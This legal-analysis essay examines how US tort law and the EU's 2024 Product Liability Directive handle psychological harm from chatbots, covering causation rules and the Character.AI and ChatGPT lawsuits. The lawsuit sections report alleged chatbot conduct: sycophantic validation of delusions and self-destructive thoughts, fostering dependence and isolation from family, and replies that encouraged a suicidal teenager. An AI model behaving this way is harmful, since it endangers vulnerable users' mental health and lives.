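Nearly half the states had adopted a version of the bystander test by 1994. California has restricted it to close relatives who are present and realise at the time that the victim is being hurt. Parents who find their child's chat logs a week after the funeral would not qualify, although their distress is as easy to foresee as Margery Dillon's.

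States have moved unevenly from stricter tests to looser ones. Missouri dropped the impact rule in 1983, but the Missouri Supreme Court later held in *Asaro v Cardinal Glennon* that bystanders could recover only if they had been in the zone of danger themselves.

### Ways around the tests

A person who inflicts emotional distress on purpose can be liable even without physical impact or danger. American courts generally also require outrageous conduct and severe distress. Product claims seldom meet these requirements. A chatbot company has no reason to want its users to suffer, and sycophancy usually results from carelessness at worst. The claim becomes more plausible if the company knew that a particular feature was pushing users into crisis and kept it anyway. A claimant would probably need internal documents to prove that.

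American courts also make exceptions for a few activities where carelessness is especially likely to cause serious distress. The traditional examples are mishandling a corpse and wrongly telling someone that a relative has died. A chatbot user could argue that offering emotional support to lonely people is another such activity. The argument is stronger against an app sold as a companion than against a general assistant that some people happen to confide in. In either case, a court would have to extend the exception.

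Other countries set different thresholds. English courts normally require a recognised psychiatric illness before they compensate mental harm on its own, and they impose further conditions when the harm results from an injury to someone else. Canadian courts don't require a diagnosis, but the disturbance must be serious and prolonged and go beyond ordinary anxieties. In both countries, the claimant must also establish duty, breach and causation.

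### The European Union's new product rules

People in the European Union will soon have a route that avoids the question of carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. Like them, it makes manufacturers liable without fault, so the claimant has to prove only that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May.)

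The directive defines software as a product. Its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain the articles, mention AI systems and cloud-based software. A free chatbot is also covered if a company supplies it commercially.

The directive also treats "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as a personal injury. The claimant doesn't have to show an impact, a near miss or a dying relative. Under the European Union's recitals, a medical professional has to certify the damage, which must affect the person's general state of health and be something that could require treatment. The recitals refer to the World Health Organization's classification of diseases as one guide. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, Parliament proposed a stricter rule during the negotiations that required a court-ordered medical expert to confirm the harm. The final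 articles don't include this requirement.

An individual would normally be unable to prove a defect in a large AI model, so the directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. For example, a user might develop psychosis after months of conversations in which a chatbot confirmed his suspicions. If he can make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its tests for sycophancy. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. If he establishes a defect and his illness is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect", the court presumes that the defect caused it. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

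The company can rebut each of these presumptions, and none of them covers the damage itself, so the claimant still has to prove that he is ill. Psychosis is easier to prove than the milder harms that chatbots may cause more often.

The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. If no safety rule addresses psychological harm from chatbots, claimants can't use this presumption, so weak regulation also makes it harder to win compensation.

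The directive limits two defences that chatbot companies might otherwise rely on: warnings and user misuse. A notice that the chatbot makes mistakes and isn't a therapist doesn't make a defective product safe, because the standard is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect. Courts also have to consider foreseeable misuse, including the ways children are likely to behave.

The other defence is to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. The European Union judges this by the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under the manufacturer's control, not by what the company knew. A company that can still update its chatbot still controls it, so it would have trouble arguing in 2027 that sycophancy was undiscoverable after Cheng and colleagues had found it in 11 leading models.

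### What the directive leaves out

The exclusion for information is the least certain. Under the recitals, information is not a product, and the rules don't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. A company could argue that a harmful reply is information, like a bad passage in a self-help book. The claimant would answer that the reply came from running software, and that manufacturers are also responsible under the recitals if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The claimant's argument seems stronger, because a chatbot, unlike a book, adapts what it produces to one person over months. But no court has yet applied the directive, and the answer matters because chatbots cause most of their psychological effects through words.

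The directive doesn't cover emotional dependence without a recognised illness, or most epistemic harms. Someone who has lost confidence in their own judgement, or fallen out with a sister on a chatbot's advice, has no claim under it unless this causes an illness that a doctor would certify. Privacy violations and discrimination don't create liability by themselves either, though other laws may cover them. Even for someone with a certified illness, compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

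Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. Products already on the market stay under the old rules. This is hard to apply to chatbots because companies keep changing the model behind the same app. The recitals describe a substantially modified product as essentially new, but an ordinary update doesn't count as a substantial modification. A company that put a much more emotionally expressive model into an existing app in 2027 could face a dispute over which rules apply.

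EU countries also have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are running late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft legislation and seven that had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in the remaining five.

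Germany has since implemented the directive. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Northern Ireland has the same deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A directive obliges governments to change their law, so if a country misses the deadline, injured people will generally have to rely on the older national rules for a while.

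Countries have little freedom to vary the directive's content, but some differences matter here. Reed Smith notes that Finland excludes the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden also propose a lower bar than "excessive difficulties" for presuming a defect or a causal link. This would help claimants in psychological harm cases, but the directive may not allow it.

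The European Commission had also proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022, but withdrew them in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

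### Do the courts' reasons hold up?

The New York Court of Appeals refused Annie Mitchell's claim, saying it expected a flood of litigation in which people could easily feign injuries and juries would have to guess at the damages. Later courts and lawyers have repeated these worries, often adding that everyday upsets would end up in court.

In *Dillon*, the California Supreme Court responded to the concern about fabricated claims by saying that fraud is possible in every kind of case and that courts exist to sort true claims from false ones. It pointed out that juries already compensated mental suffering when it accompanied another recognised injury, even though this suffering was generally harder to prove than the physical effects of shock. Since at least 1348, when a tavern-keeper's wife sued a customer who had thrown a hatchet at her and missed, defendants had suggested that emotional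 injuries might be fake.

The tests are also poor at detecting fraud. A falling lamp globe doesn't show that a person's later distress is genuine, and Carlisle had medical witnesses but no near miss. The Third Circuit addressed this problem more directly by looking at the evidence for the injury itself.

*Dillon* was an easy case in one respect, though, because nobody doubts that a mother suffers when she sees her child killed. A claim that a chatbot has made someone withdrawn is less credible on its face, and Osman found that assessment tools can miss people who are faking. Chat logs would help because they record what the chatbot wrote and how many hours the person spent with it. They are much better evidence than a witness's memory of what a horse did, but they don't establish that the chatbot caused the harm.

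The worry about unlimited claims is more serious for chatbots than it was for cars. According to a lecture outline from the Christian Legal Society (2023), Justice Burke objected in his *Dillon* dissent that the majority's decision would allow limitless liability. But a careless driver can traumatise only the few people who see the accident. If the 1.2 million people who show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in a given week each had a valid claim for $5,000, OpenAI would owe $6 billion.

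Large total liability is not in itself a reason to refuse claims. If a carmaker sold a million cars with bad brakes, its liability would be large because the harm was large, and courts would not refuse injured drivers' claims just because there were so many. Concern about the total is more persuasive when a company can't tell beforehand what it has to prevent, or when awards exceed the harm. The majority in *Dillon* thought foreseeability was a sufficient limit on liability. It also argued that the concept of duty was a nineteenth-century device for restraining generous juries, so courts that denied a duty were making a policy choice.

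How well a foreseeability test works for chatbots depends on whose reactions a company must foresee. *Dillon* quotes a textbook under which the defendant should foresee a shock severe enough to injure "a person normally constituted". Many people harmed by chatbots may already be vulnerable, so a company could argue that an ordinary user would not have been harmed. But a company that has estimated how many of its users show signs of psychosis can hardly say that it didn't foresee vulnerable users.

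The best reason for restricting these claims is that many emotional harms are trivial. Nearly everyone is upset by something most weeks, and courts can't compensate all of it. This justifies a threshold of severity, but the physical tests don't measure severity. Gottshall's weeks in an institution did not by themselves satisfy the zone-of-danger test, though a person who was in the zone could recover in an afternoon. A diagnosis is a rough measure of severity, as is the Canadian requirement of serious and prolonged disturbance.

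The tests have also affected men and women unequally. Chamallas and Kerber's *Law of Fright* (1990) traces their history through claims by women. The end of the impact rule, which they date to the 1930s, made it easier to recover for miscarriages and stillbirths caused by fright. Mothers in some states could not recover for the shock of seeing a careless driver injure their child until after *Dillon*. The impact rule didn't mention sex, but courts that refused to compensate miscarriages caused by fright were denying recovery for an injury that only women suffer. This history is a reason to be suspicious when courts treat one kind of suffering as inherently less believable than another, though it doesn't prove that the worry about fraud was insincere.

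States that relaxed their rules offer some evidence about whether the predicted flood of claims occurred. Most of the major industrial states had the impact test in 1908, and by 1994 all but a few jurisdictions had abandoned it. If claims had overwhelmed the courts, some of those states would probably have restored it. But they kept other limits, and California's later restriction on bystanders' claims suggests that its judges thought *Dillon* had gone too far. Counts of claims before and after each change would be better evidence.

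### Four users of one chatbot

Suppose a company releases an update without running a routine test. The test would have shown that after a long conversation the chatbot agrees with almost anything. Four users come to harm:

- Anna becomes convinced that her situation is hopeless, and dies by suicide.
- Ben survives a suicide attempt with a permanent physical injury.
- Chloe develops a psychosis and spends a month in hospital, physically unhurt.
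- Dan drops his friends and talks to the chatbot for five hours a day, but has no illness that a doctor would diagnose.

Assume that each of them, or their family, can prove that the defect caused the harm. This is a generous assumption, especially if the only evidence is a slightly higher rate of such harm among users.

| | US claim for bodily harm | US claim for emotional harm alone | EU directive |
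|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna** | Her family can sue over her death | Her parents can sue over their own trauma only if they meet a bystander or zone-of-danger test | Her heirs can claim; her parents' own trauma depends on national law |
| **Ben** | He can sue | He has a bodily injury, so he would rely on that | He can claim, but a court may reduce the award if he was partly at fault |
| **Chloe** | None | She fails the impact and zone-of-danger tests; she needs an exception, such as one for special undertakings | She can claim if a doctor certifies the illness |
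| **Dan** | None | He fails the same tests, and has no illness to support an exception | None |

Anna's family and Ben have a claim in principle, but may still lose. The company will argue that suicide is a person's own act and breaks the chain of causation. American courts have traditionally often accepted this argument, and families who sue chatbot companies have to overcome it.

Chloe's position differs most between the two systems. Her illness may be more disabling than Ben's injury, but in most American states she would need a court to make an exception. The EU directive treats her illness as a personal injury, like his. Dan has no claim under either system. He might meet the Canadian threshold if he could show that his disturbance was serious and prolonged, but he would first have to think of himself as harmed.

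These rules affect how much precaution a company has reason to take. Suppose the defect causes one death like Anna's, for which fair compensation would be $5 million; four injuries like Ben's, at $500,000 each; 20 psychoses like Chloe's, at $300,000 each; and 5,000 cases of dependence like Dan's, at $2,000 each. The harm totals $23 million, including $10 million for cases like Dan's.

If everyone who has a claim wins, and Chloe's group gets no exception in America, the company pays $7 million under the American rules and $13 million under the directive. Suppose it could have prevented all the harm by spending $10 million on testing. If it cared only about liability, it would have tested under the directive but not under the American rules. If the tests had cost $15 million, it would have skipped them under both, although they would have prevented $23 million of harm.

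## Why small added risks across many people are hard to prove in court

The example of Anna, Ben, Chloe and Dan assumed that each could prove what caused the harm, which a real company would dispute. Suppose good studies found that heavy use of a chatbot raises the yearly rate of depression from 5% to 6%. That would be strong evidence that the chatbot makes people ill, but a depressed user who sued on that evidence alone would lose.

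American courts ask two questions about causation, which the Supreme Court of Texas sets out in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza, et al* (2011). General causation is whether a product can cause an illness in people, and specific causation is whether it caused the claimant's illness. Studies compare groups, so they provide direct evidence of general causation, but courts can only infer specific causation from them.

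The two questions merge when an illness has only one possible cause. A teaching module for lawyers from the National Academies gives the example of DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. In the 1960s, young women began to develop a vaginal cancer that doctors had previously seen only in middle-aged or older women, and researchers traced it to DES that their mothers had taken. A young woman with this cancer hardly needed further proof that DES had caused it. A diagnosis of depression or psychosis doesn't establish the cause in this way, because almost all mental disorders have several causes, as Höfler (2005) notes in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*.

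### The doubling rule

Let *p* be the rate of an illness among people who don't use a product, and RR the relative risk. Users then fall ill at a rate of RR × *p*. A share *p* of them would have fallen ill anyway, so the product accounts for the remaining (RR − 1) × *p*. Dividing this by the total gives the attributable fraction, the share of cases among users that the product caused:

(RR − 1)*p* / (RR × *p*) = (RR − 1)/RR

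At a relative risk of 1.5, 33% of the cases among a product's users are in excess of the number expected without it. At a relative risk of 2 the share is 50%, and at 3 it is 67%. If a court knows only that a claimant used the product and fell ill, this share is the natural estimate of the probability that the product caused the illness. Civil claimants have to show that their version is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50% and so a relative risk above 2.

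The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995). Two children had been born with shortened limbs after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. About one in 1,000 babies has such a defect anyway, so the court required evidence of more than two in 1,000 among mothers who took the drug. None of the children's experts claimed the rate was that high. The case was also weak because every published study had concluded that Bendectin did not cause birth defects.

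Texas adopted a similar rule in another Bendectin case, *Havner* (1997). The court gave the example of a disease that affects six in 1,000 people who don't take a drug and nine in 1,000 who do. Six of those nine would have become ill anyway. The drug would be the more likely cause of a user's illness only if more than twelve in 1,000 users got the disease.

Leonel Garza, a 71-year-old with a long history of heart disease, died of a probable heart attack after taking the painkiller Vioxx for less than a month. A jury awarded his family $7 million plus punitive damages. The Supreme Court of Texas reversed the award because the family lacked what the rule required: two sound studies showing a statistically significant doubling of the risk.

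### Five billion dollars of harm and no liability

Suppose 10 million people use a chatbot heavily. In a normal year 5% of them, or 500,000, would become depressed. If heavy use carries a relative risk of 1.2, 600,000 become depressed instead, and the chatbot caused 100,000 of those cases. Nobody can tell which 100,000, and for each of the 600,000 people the probability that the chatbot caused their depression is the same 17%.

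Another product with the same number of users carries a relative risk of 20 for a rare disease that normally affects one person in 100,000 each year. Each case of either illness does $50,000 of damage.

| | Depression | Rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the product | 500,000 | 100 |
| Relative risk | 1.2 | 20 |
| Actual cases | 600,000 | 2,000 |
| Cases the product caused | 100,000 | 1,900 |
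| Probability for each claimant | 17% | 95% |
| Harm the product caused | $5 billion | $95 million |
| Liability if everyone sues on statistics alone | $0 | $100 million |

The maker of the second product pays for slightly more harm than it caused, while the chatbot company pays nothing, although it caused over 50 times as much harm. The chatbot company would have to cause more than 500,000 cases of depression a year among these users before any of them could win a case using statistical evidence.

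Companies sometimes pay without losing in court. After thousands of people sued over Vioxx and a few cases went to trial with mixed results, Merck agreed to a $4.85 billion settlement fund. But one of Merck's own clinical trials had found five times as many cardiovascular problems with Vioxx as with another painkiller, which gave the company more reason to settle than a relative risk of 1.2 would have.

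A relative risk of 1.2 is also hard to establish. A randomised trial would need to follow about 8,000 people in each group for a year to reliably detect a rise from 5% to 6%. Kirk and colleagues' main trial had about 400 people per version of the chatbot and lasted four weeks.

Observational studies can be larger, but they are open to confounding, which occurs when a third factor produces the link between an exposure and a harm. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, give judges an invented study in which drinkers get emphysema twice as often as non-drinkers. The difference disappears once the researchers look at smokers and non-smokers separately, because the drinkers were more likely to smoke. Loneliness could confound a study of chatbots and depression in the same way.

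### Objections to the cut-off

The Ninth Circuit wrote that a relative risk below 2 "actually tends to disprove legal causation". Statisticians and epidemiologists disagree. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) shows that the formula behind this threshold gives only the lowest probability of causation consistent with the data.

Dawid and colleagues give the example of a trial in which 12% of people with a headache recover without aspirin and 30% recover with it. Ann takes aspirin and recovers. If everyone who would have recovered anyway still does, and aspirin cures another 18%, the probability that it cured Ann is 18/30, or 60%. But the trial would have given the same totals if aspirin had stopped those 12% from recovering and cured a different 30%, in which case it certainly cured Ann. Dawid and colleagues can therefore conclude only that the probability is between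 60% and 100%.

A chatbot could plausibly make some people depressed and protect others, since some studies find that chatbots reduce loneliness. Suppose 500,000 heavy users would have become depressed without the chatbot, and it prevented 200,000 of those cases and caused 300,000 new ones. There would be 600,000 cases and a relative risk of only 1.2, even though the chatbot caused half of the cases. A claimant can't win with this argument, because the claimant has the burden of proof and nobody knows the real numbers. But a company can't cite a low relative risk as proof that it did no harm.

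The formula also leaves out illnesses that the product only brought forward. Höfler, drawing on work by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland, explains that courts treat an exposure as a cause if the illness would otherwise have come later. If a chatbot makes someone depressed in March who would otherwise have become depressed in December, the yearly count stays the same. Fair compensation would be smaller for nine extra months of illness than for an illness that would never otherwise have happened, so leaving these cases out affects the number of valid claims more than the total harm.

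Some courts wrongly refuse to use population studies to decide what caused a particular person's illness. South Korea's Supreme Court would not infer from such studies that smoking had caused two men's lung cancer, because lung cancer has many causes. Broadbent (2015) replies in *Epidemiological evidence in law* that this would make sense only if the law required certainty. If smokers get lung cancer 20 times as often as non-smokers, the probability that smoking caused a typical smoker's lung cancer is at least 95%.

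Not all American courts apply the cut-off strictly. The Ninth Circuit limited its own Bendectin ruling when it decided *In re Hanford Nuclear Reservation Litigation*, a case about people exposed to radiation. It held that the trial court was wrong to rely on cases about whether a substance can cause harm, because radiation is already known to be toxic. Chatbots are closer to Bendectin, because researchers haven't settled whether they can cause depression.

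### How much of this is about the mind

The formula doesn't depend on whether the illness is mental. Garza's family lost a case over a heart attack. In a later Texas case over mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, the Bostics lost their jury verdict on appeal because they had not identified the level of exposure that doubles the risk. A dissenting opinion (Justia, 2014) called the majority's reasoning illogical because even low exposure can cause the disease.

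Air pollution usually falls far short of doubling death rates, so a person with lung disease who sued a factory on statistics alone would lose for the same reason as a depressed chatbot user. This part of the gap comes from the harm being diffuse. Governments limit pollution anyway because a regulator needs to establish only general causation, according to the National Academies module, and can act on smaller risks when many people are exposed. According to Judge Jack Weinstein, an agency may even regulate a toxic substance "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship" (quoted in *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* on the legal blog Tortini, 2014). The doubling rule therefore leaves people less protected where no regulator covers the harm.

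The rule indirectly makes mental harm harder to prove, because depression and anxiety are so common. If a product caused 100,000 cases of a disease that normally affects 100 of its users, the cause would be obvious, but 100,000 extra cases of depression would barely stand out from the cases that would have occurred anyway.

### What chat logs can add

Claimants can get past 50% with evidence about themselves. The National Academies module describes an early case in which a factory worker named Stubbs caught typhoid and sued the city of Rochester, New York, after sewage contaminated part of its water supply in 1910. The city argued that he had to rule out every other way of catching it, including contact with a carrier on the streetcar. The court disagreed. Stubbs had drunk the factory's water every day, 58 other people who drank water in the district had also fallen ill, and the city had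 180 typhoid cases in four months, compared with 43 in the other eight months.

A chat log can work in a similar way. Suppose the probability that a chatbot caused a user's depression starts at 17%, or odds of 1 to 5. His log shows months of good spirits, then a decline in which the chatbot repeatedly advised him to avoid his friends. If that pattern is ten times as likely to appear when the chatbot caused the depression as when it didn't, the odds become 10 to 5, or 67%. If it is less than five times as likely, the probability stays below 50%. Nobody has measured these ratios for chatbots, so a court would have to estimate them roughly.

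Claimants can also look for a comparison that fits them better. The Ninth Circuit gives the example of a woman who smokes but doesn't drink. A study might find a relative risk of only 1.5 for smokers in general, but more than 2 when it compares non-drinking smokers with non-drinking non-smokers. A chatbot user with no history of mental illness could look for a similar comparison, if a study had recorded users' histories.

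Logs can help the company too. If the 19-year-old described by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas had sued, the company could have pointed out that he had delusions before he began spending his evenings with an AI. Logs are also less useful as evidence when the harm is a gradual withdrawal from friends than when it is a delusion that a chatbot explicitly confirmed.

### Suicide as an intervening cause

Chat logs are central to the lawsuits over suicides, some of which Ayanian summarises in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. According to the complaint filed by Adam Raine's parents, the 16-year-old worried that they would blame themselves for his death, and ChatGPT told him that he didn't owe anyone his survival. A logged exchange like this is stronger evidence of specific causation than any relative risk.

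Families also have to overcome the traditional American rule that suicide is an intervening cause, which ends the responsibility of anyone who acted wrongly before it. Courts make exceptions if the defendant's wrong caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse, or if the defendant had a duty to keep the person safe, as a jail or psychiatric hospital does. Some courts ask more broadly whether the suicide was foreseeable.

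The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness as well as his death, an allegation that would fit the exception for illness. The exception for jails and hospitals is harder to apply, because a chatbot company has no custody of its users. California's test for factual causation is more favourable to families, because the defendant's conduct only has to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims to depend on causation and on the facts of each case.

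Unlike the doubling rule, the traditional rule on suicide gives harm less weight because it comes about through the mind. The reason is that people are normally responsible for what they choose to do. That reason is weaker for a child or someone in a psychosis, and weaker still if the person decided during a conversation with the product.

### Proposed repairs

Under proportional liability, a company pays each claimant the value of their harm multiplied by the probability that the company caused it. The legal scholar David Rosenberg and the economist Steven Shavell argued for versions of this in the 1980s. In the depression example, each of the 600,000 claimants would receive about $8,300. The company would pay $5 billion in total, equal to the harm it had caused, so it would have the right incentive to make the chatbot safer.

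Proportional liability works much less well as compensation. The 100,000 people whom the chatbot harmed would get a sixth of what they lost, and 500,000 others would get money for an illness it hadn't caused. The Ninth Circuit admitted that its own rule leaves some injured people with nothing, but noted that paying everyone who might have been affected mostly pays people the defendant didn't harm. Whether proportional liability is an improvement depends on whether tort law is mainly supposed to deter harm or to make each wrongdoer compensate their own victim.

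It also makes the amount owed depend on a relative risk that researchers can't yet estimate well. The company would owe $2.5 billion if the relative risk were 1.1 and $7.5 billion if it were 1.3, and confounding could easily produce either relative risk for a harmless chatbot. Compensation schemes for radiation-related cancer do use the probability of causation. *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that South Korea has calculated it for such claims since 2005. Those schemes can draw on decades of data about how cancer rates vary with dose. Chatbot companies know how many hours each person has used their products, but there is no comparable data on how much depression each extra hour causes.

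Market-share liability helps plaintiffs who can't identify which company made the product that harmed them. Many companies made DES, and by the time the daughters of women who took it fell ill, they often couldn't find out which company had made the pills. California's courts let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of the market. This doesn't help a chatbot user, who normally knows which company's product she used but can't prove that it made her ill.

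Some American states let people who have been exposed to a toxin, but are not yet ill, claim the cost of medical check-ups. Under a similar rule, heavy chatbot users could claim the cost of screening for depression. They would have to show that the chatbot raised their risk, but not which users had become depressed because of it. At $100 a person, screening all 10 million heavy users would cost $1 billion. Most of the depression found would have occurred anyway, though people could still benefit from having it treated. But screening does little good unless treatment is available afterwards, and it makes the chatbot safer only if the company changes it in response to the cost.

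A public authority can avoid the problem of specific causation if a statute lets it sue over harm to the population, as some American attorneys general are trying to do with chatbots. Dawid and colleagues mention the case of a state health department that sues a tobacco company for hiding what it knew about the risks. The damages then depend on how many lives the information would have saved, and the state doesn't have to identify the people who died. In the same way, a state with a tenth of the 10 million heavy chatbot users could claim for 10,000 extra cases of depression. Officials may have other priorities, though, and the money may never reach the people who were ill. The state would still need a study good enough to show that the relative risk is 1.2 and not 1.0, and the chatbot company holds much of the data for it.

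## What chatbot and social media lawsuits have achieved so far

The first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in the United States ended in a settlement, so no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused the death. Megan Garcia filed the suit in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide that February. She sued Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters and celebrities.

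The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) summarised Garcia's account in a May order. Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. Within a few months he was spending more time alone in his room and had quit the school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the character Daenerys and felt he had fallen in love with her. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. He found it five days later and asked the chatbot what it would say if he came home to it right now. It replied "please do my sweet king", and he killed himself moments later.

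For most of those ten months, Sewell's decline resembled that of the man who slowly stops writing to his friends. His parents noticed it, but neither they nor the professional who examined him connected it to a chatbot. There would probably have been no lawsuit if he had lived.

### What the May 2025 order decided

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had built a language model before leaving to start the company. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, product liability, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. All the defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case.

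On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and decides whether those facts would plausibly make the defendant liable. Conway's ruling allowed Garcia to go on and gather evidence, but no evidence had been tested yet, so it didn't establish that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. Other courts may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

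Strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, applies only to products. Courts generally don't count words, images or ideas as products, and the defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Conway held that it was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. Her examples of design choices were the lack of age checks, the lack of ways to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms, such as typing "Uhm". The sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide were content. Conway accepted that the conversations may have harmed Sewell, but said the alleged design defects had made them possible.

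On negligence, she was not persuaded that the company owed Sewell the kind of duty a hospital owes a patient in its custody. But she found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty on broader grounds, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it. She also let the claims against Google continue. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing power for the app, and that its own researchers had warned of the dangers.

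Conway rejected only one claim outright, the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. That claim requires outrageous conduct, which she noted "typically requires offensive physical contact" under Florida law, and Sewell had met the characters only through a screen. Even if the conduct was outrageous, it was aimed at Sewell, not his mother, who wasn't present and learned about it only after his death. Garcia could therefore keep suing over her son's death but not over her own distress.

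The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope, or that plaintiffs' lawyers may eventually overwhelm the AI industry.

### The January 2026 settlement

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

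Some of the families in this group sued over psychological harm rather than a death, so the companies were willing to settle at least some claims of that kind. Because the terms are undisclosed, outsiders can't tell whether those families received less than the bereaved ones, or how much less.

The settlement also left the argument about strict liability open. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, opposes strict liability for AI because courts see the harm in front of them but not the benefits spread across everyone else. That is a fair point about what a trial can show, but a trial over one death also leaves out small harms to many other users. His argument therefore doesn't establish that chatbots do more good than harm, and it is a better argument for having a regulator weigh both than for rejecting strict liability.

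### *Raine* and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his death at age 16. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his self-destructive thoughts and worked to displace his family. OpenAI's formal answer disputes the cause of his death and cites problems he already had. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the company as saying that ChatGPT refused to respond to many of Adam's queries about self-harm and directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources or people he trusted.

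Both accounts could be true of the same chat logs. A jury might see a hundred crisis line referrals as proof that the safeguard worked or as a sign that it wasn't working. There is little evidence that crisis line numbers help anyone, which strengthens the second reading.

*Raine* is now part of a larger proceeding in San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), JCCP 5431. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, which lets one judge manage the evidence and common legal questions while the claims remain separate. OpenAI supported the request, and Adam's parents opposed it. Murphy also paused the cases until a trial judge took over, and he did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

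The plaintiffs' lawyers called their petition "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", but their legal theory is ordinary product liability. They allege that OpenAI encouraged dependence through features including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability. The first eight cases all concern the model GPT-4o and harm from April 2025 onwards.

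*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by late July, that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, and that the litigation could last for years. The court was still organising the litigation in early August, a year after *Raine* began, when Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a steering committee for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

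Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, and his estate alleges in a federal lawsuit that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 the judge issued another procedural ruling, refusing to put the suit aside in favour of a state case about the killing. The judge doubted that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

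OpenAI's defence changes when a user hurts someone else. A woman is suing the company over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which she alleges ChatGPT encouraged. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. This defence would be harder to make under Conway's approach in *Garcia*, because she asked only whether the defendant had created a general, foreseeable risk.

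### Plaintiffs who survived

Five of the first eight coordinated cases concern deaths. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks allege that ChatGPT caused them a delusional disorder. Madden and Irwin also allege suicidal thoughts. The petition's summary of Brooks's case doesn't mention any, so his case comes closest of the eight to testing whether a company is liable for a mental illness alone.

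Four of the bereaved families have an argument that these survivors lack, because California makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide but not to encourage a delusion. A defendant who breaks a law meant to protect people can be found negligent for that reason.

In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced suits for two more survivors, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. Both say ChatGPT manipulated them for months until they developed psychosis. Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted reliable information. Their lawyers say both are recovering. The group filed a third suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who allegedly came to believe, after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT, that life was suffering and death was freedom.

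Hill and Works are in much the same position as Chloe in the earlier example, who had a serious mental illness but no bodily injury. Their lawyers also allege physical harm, and the petition in the coordinated cases describes all eight users as having "serious physical and mental health injuries". Lawyers have good reason to do this, because a claim for bodily harm avoids the restrictions on claims for emotional harm.

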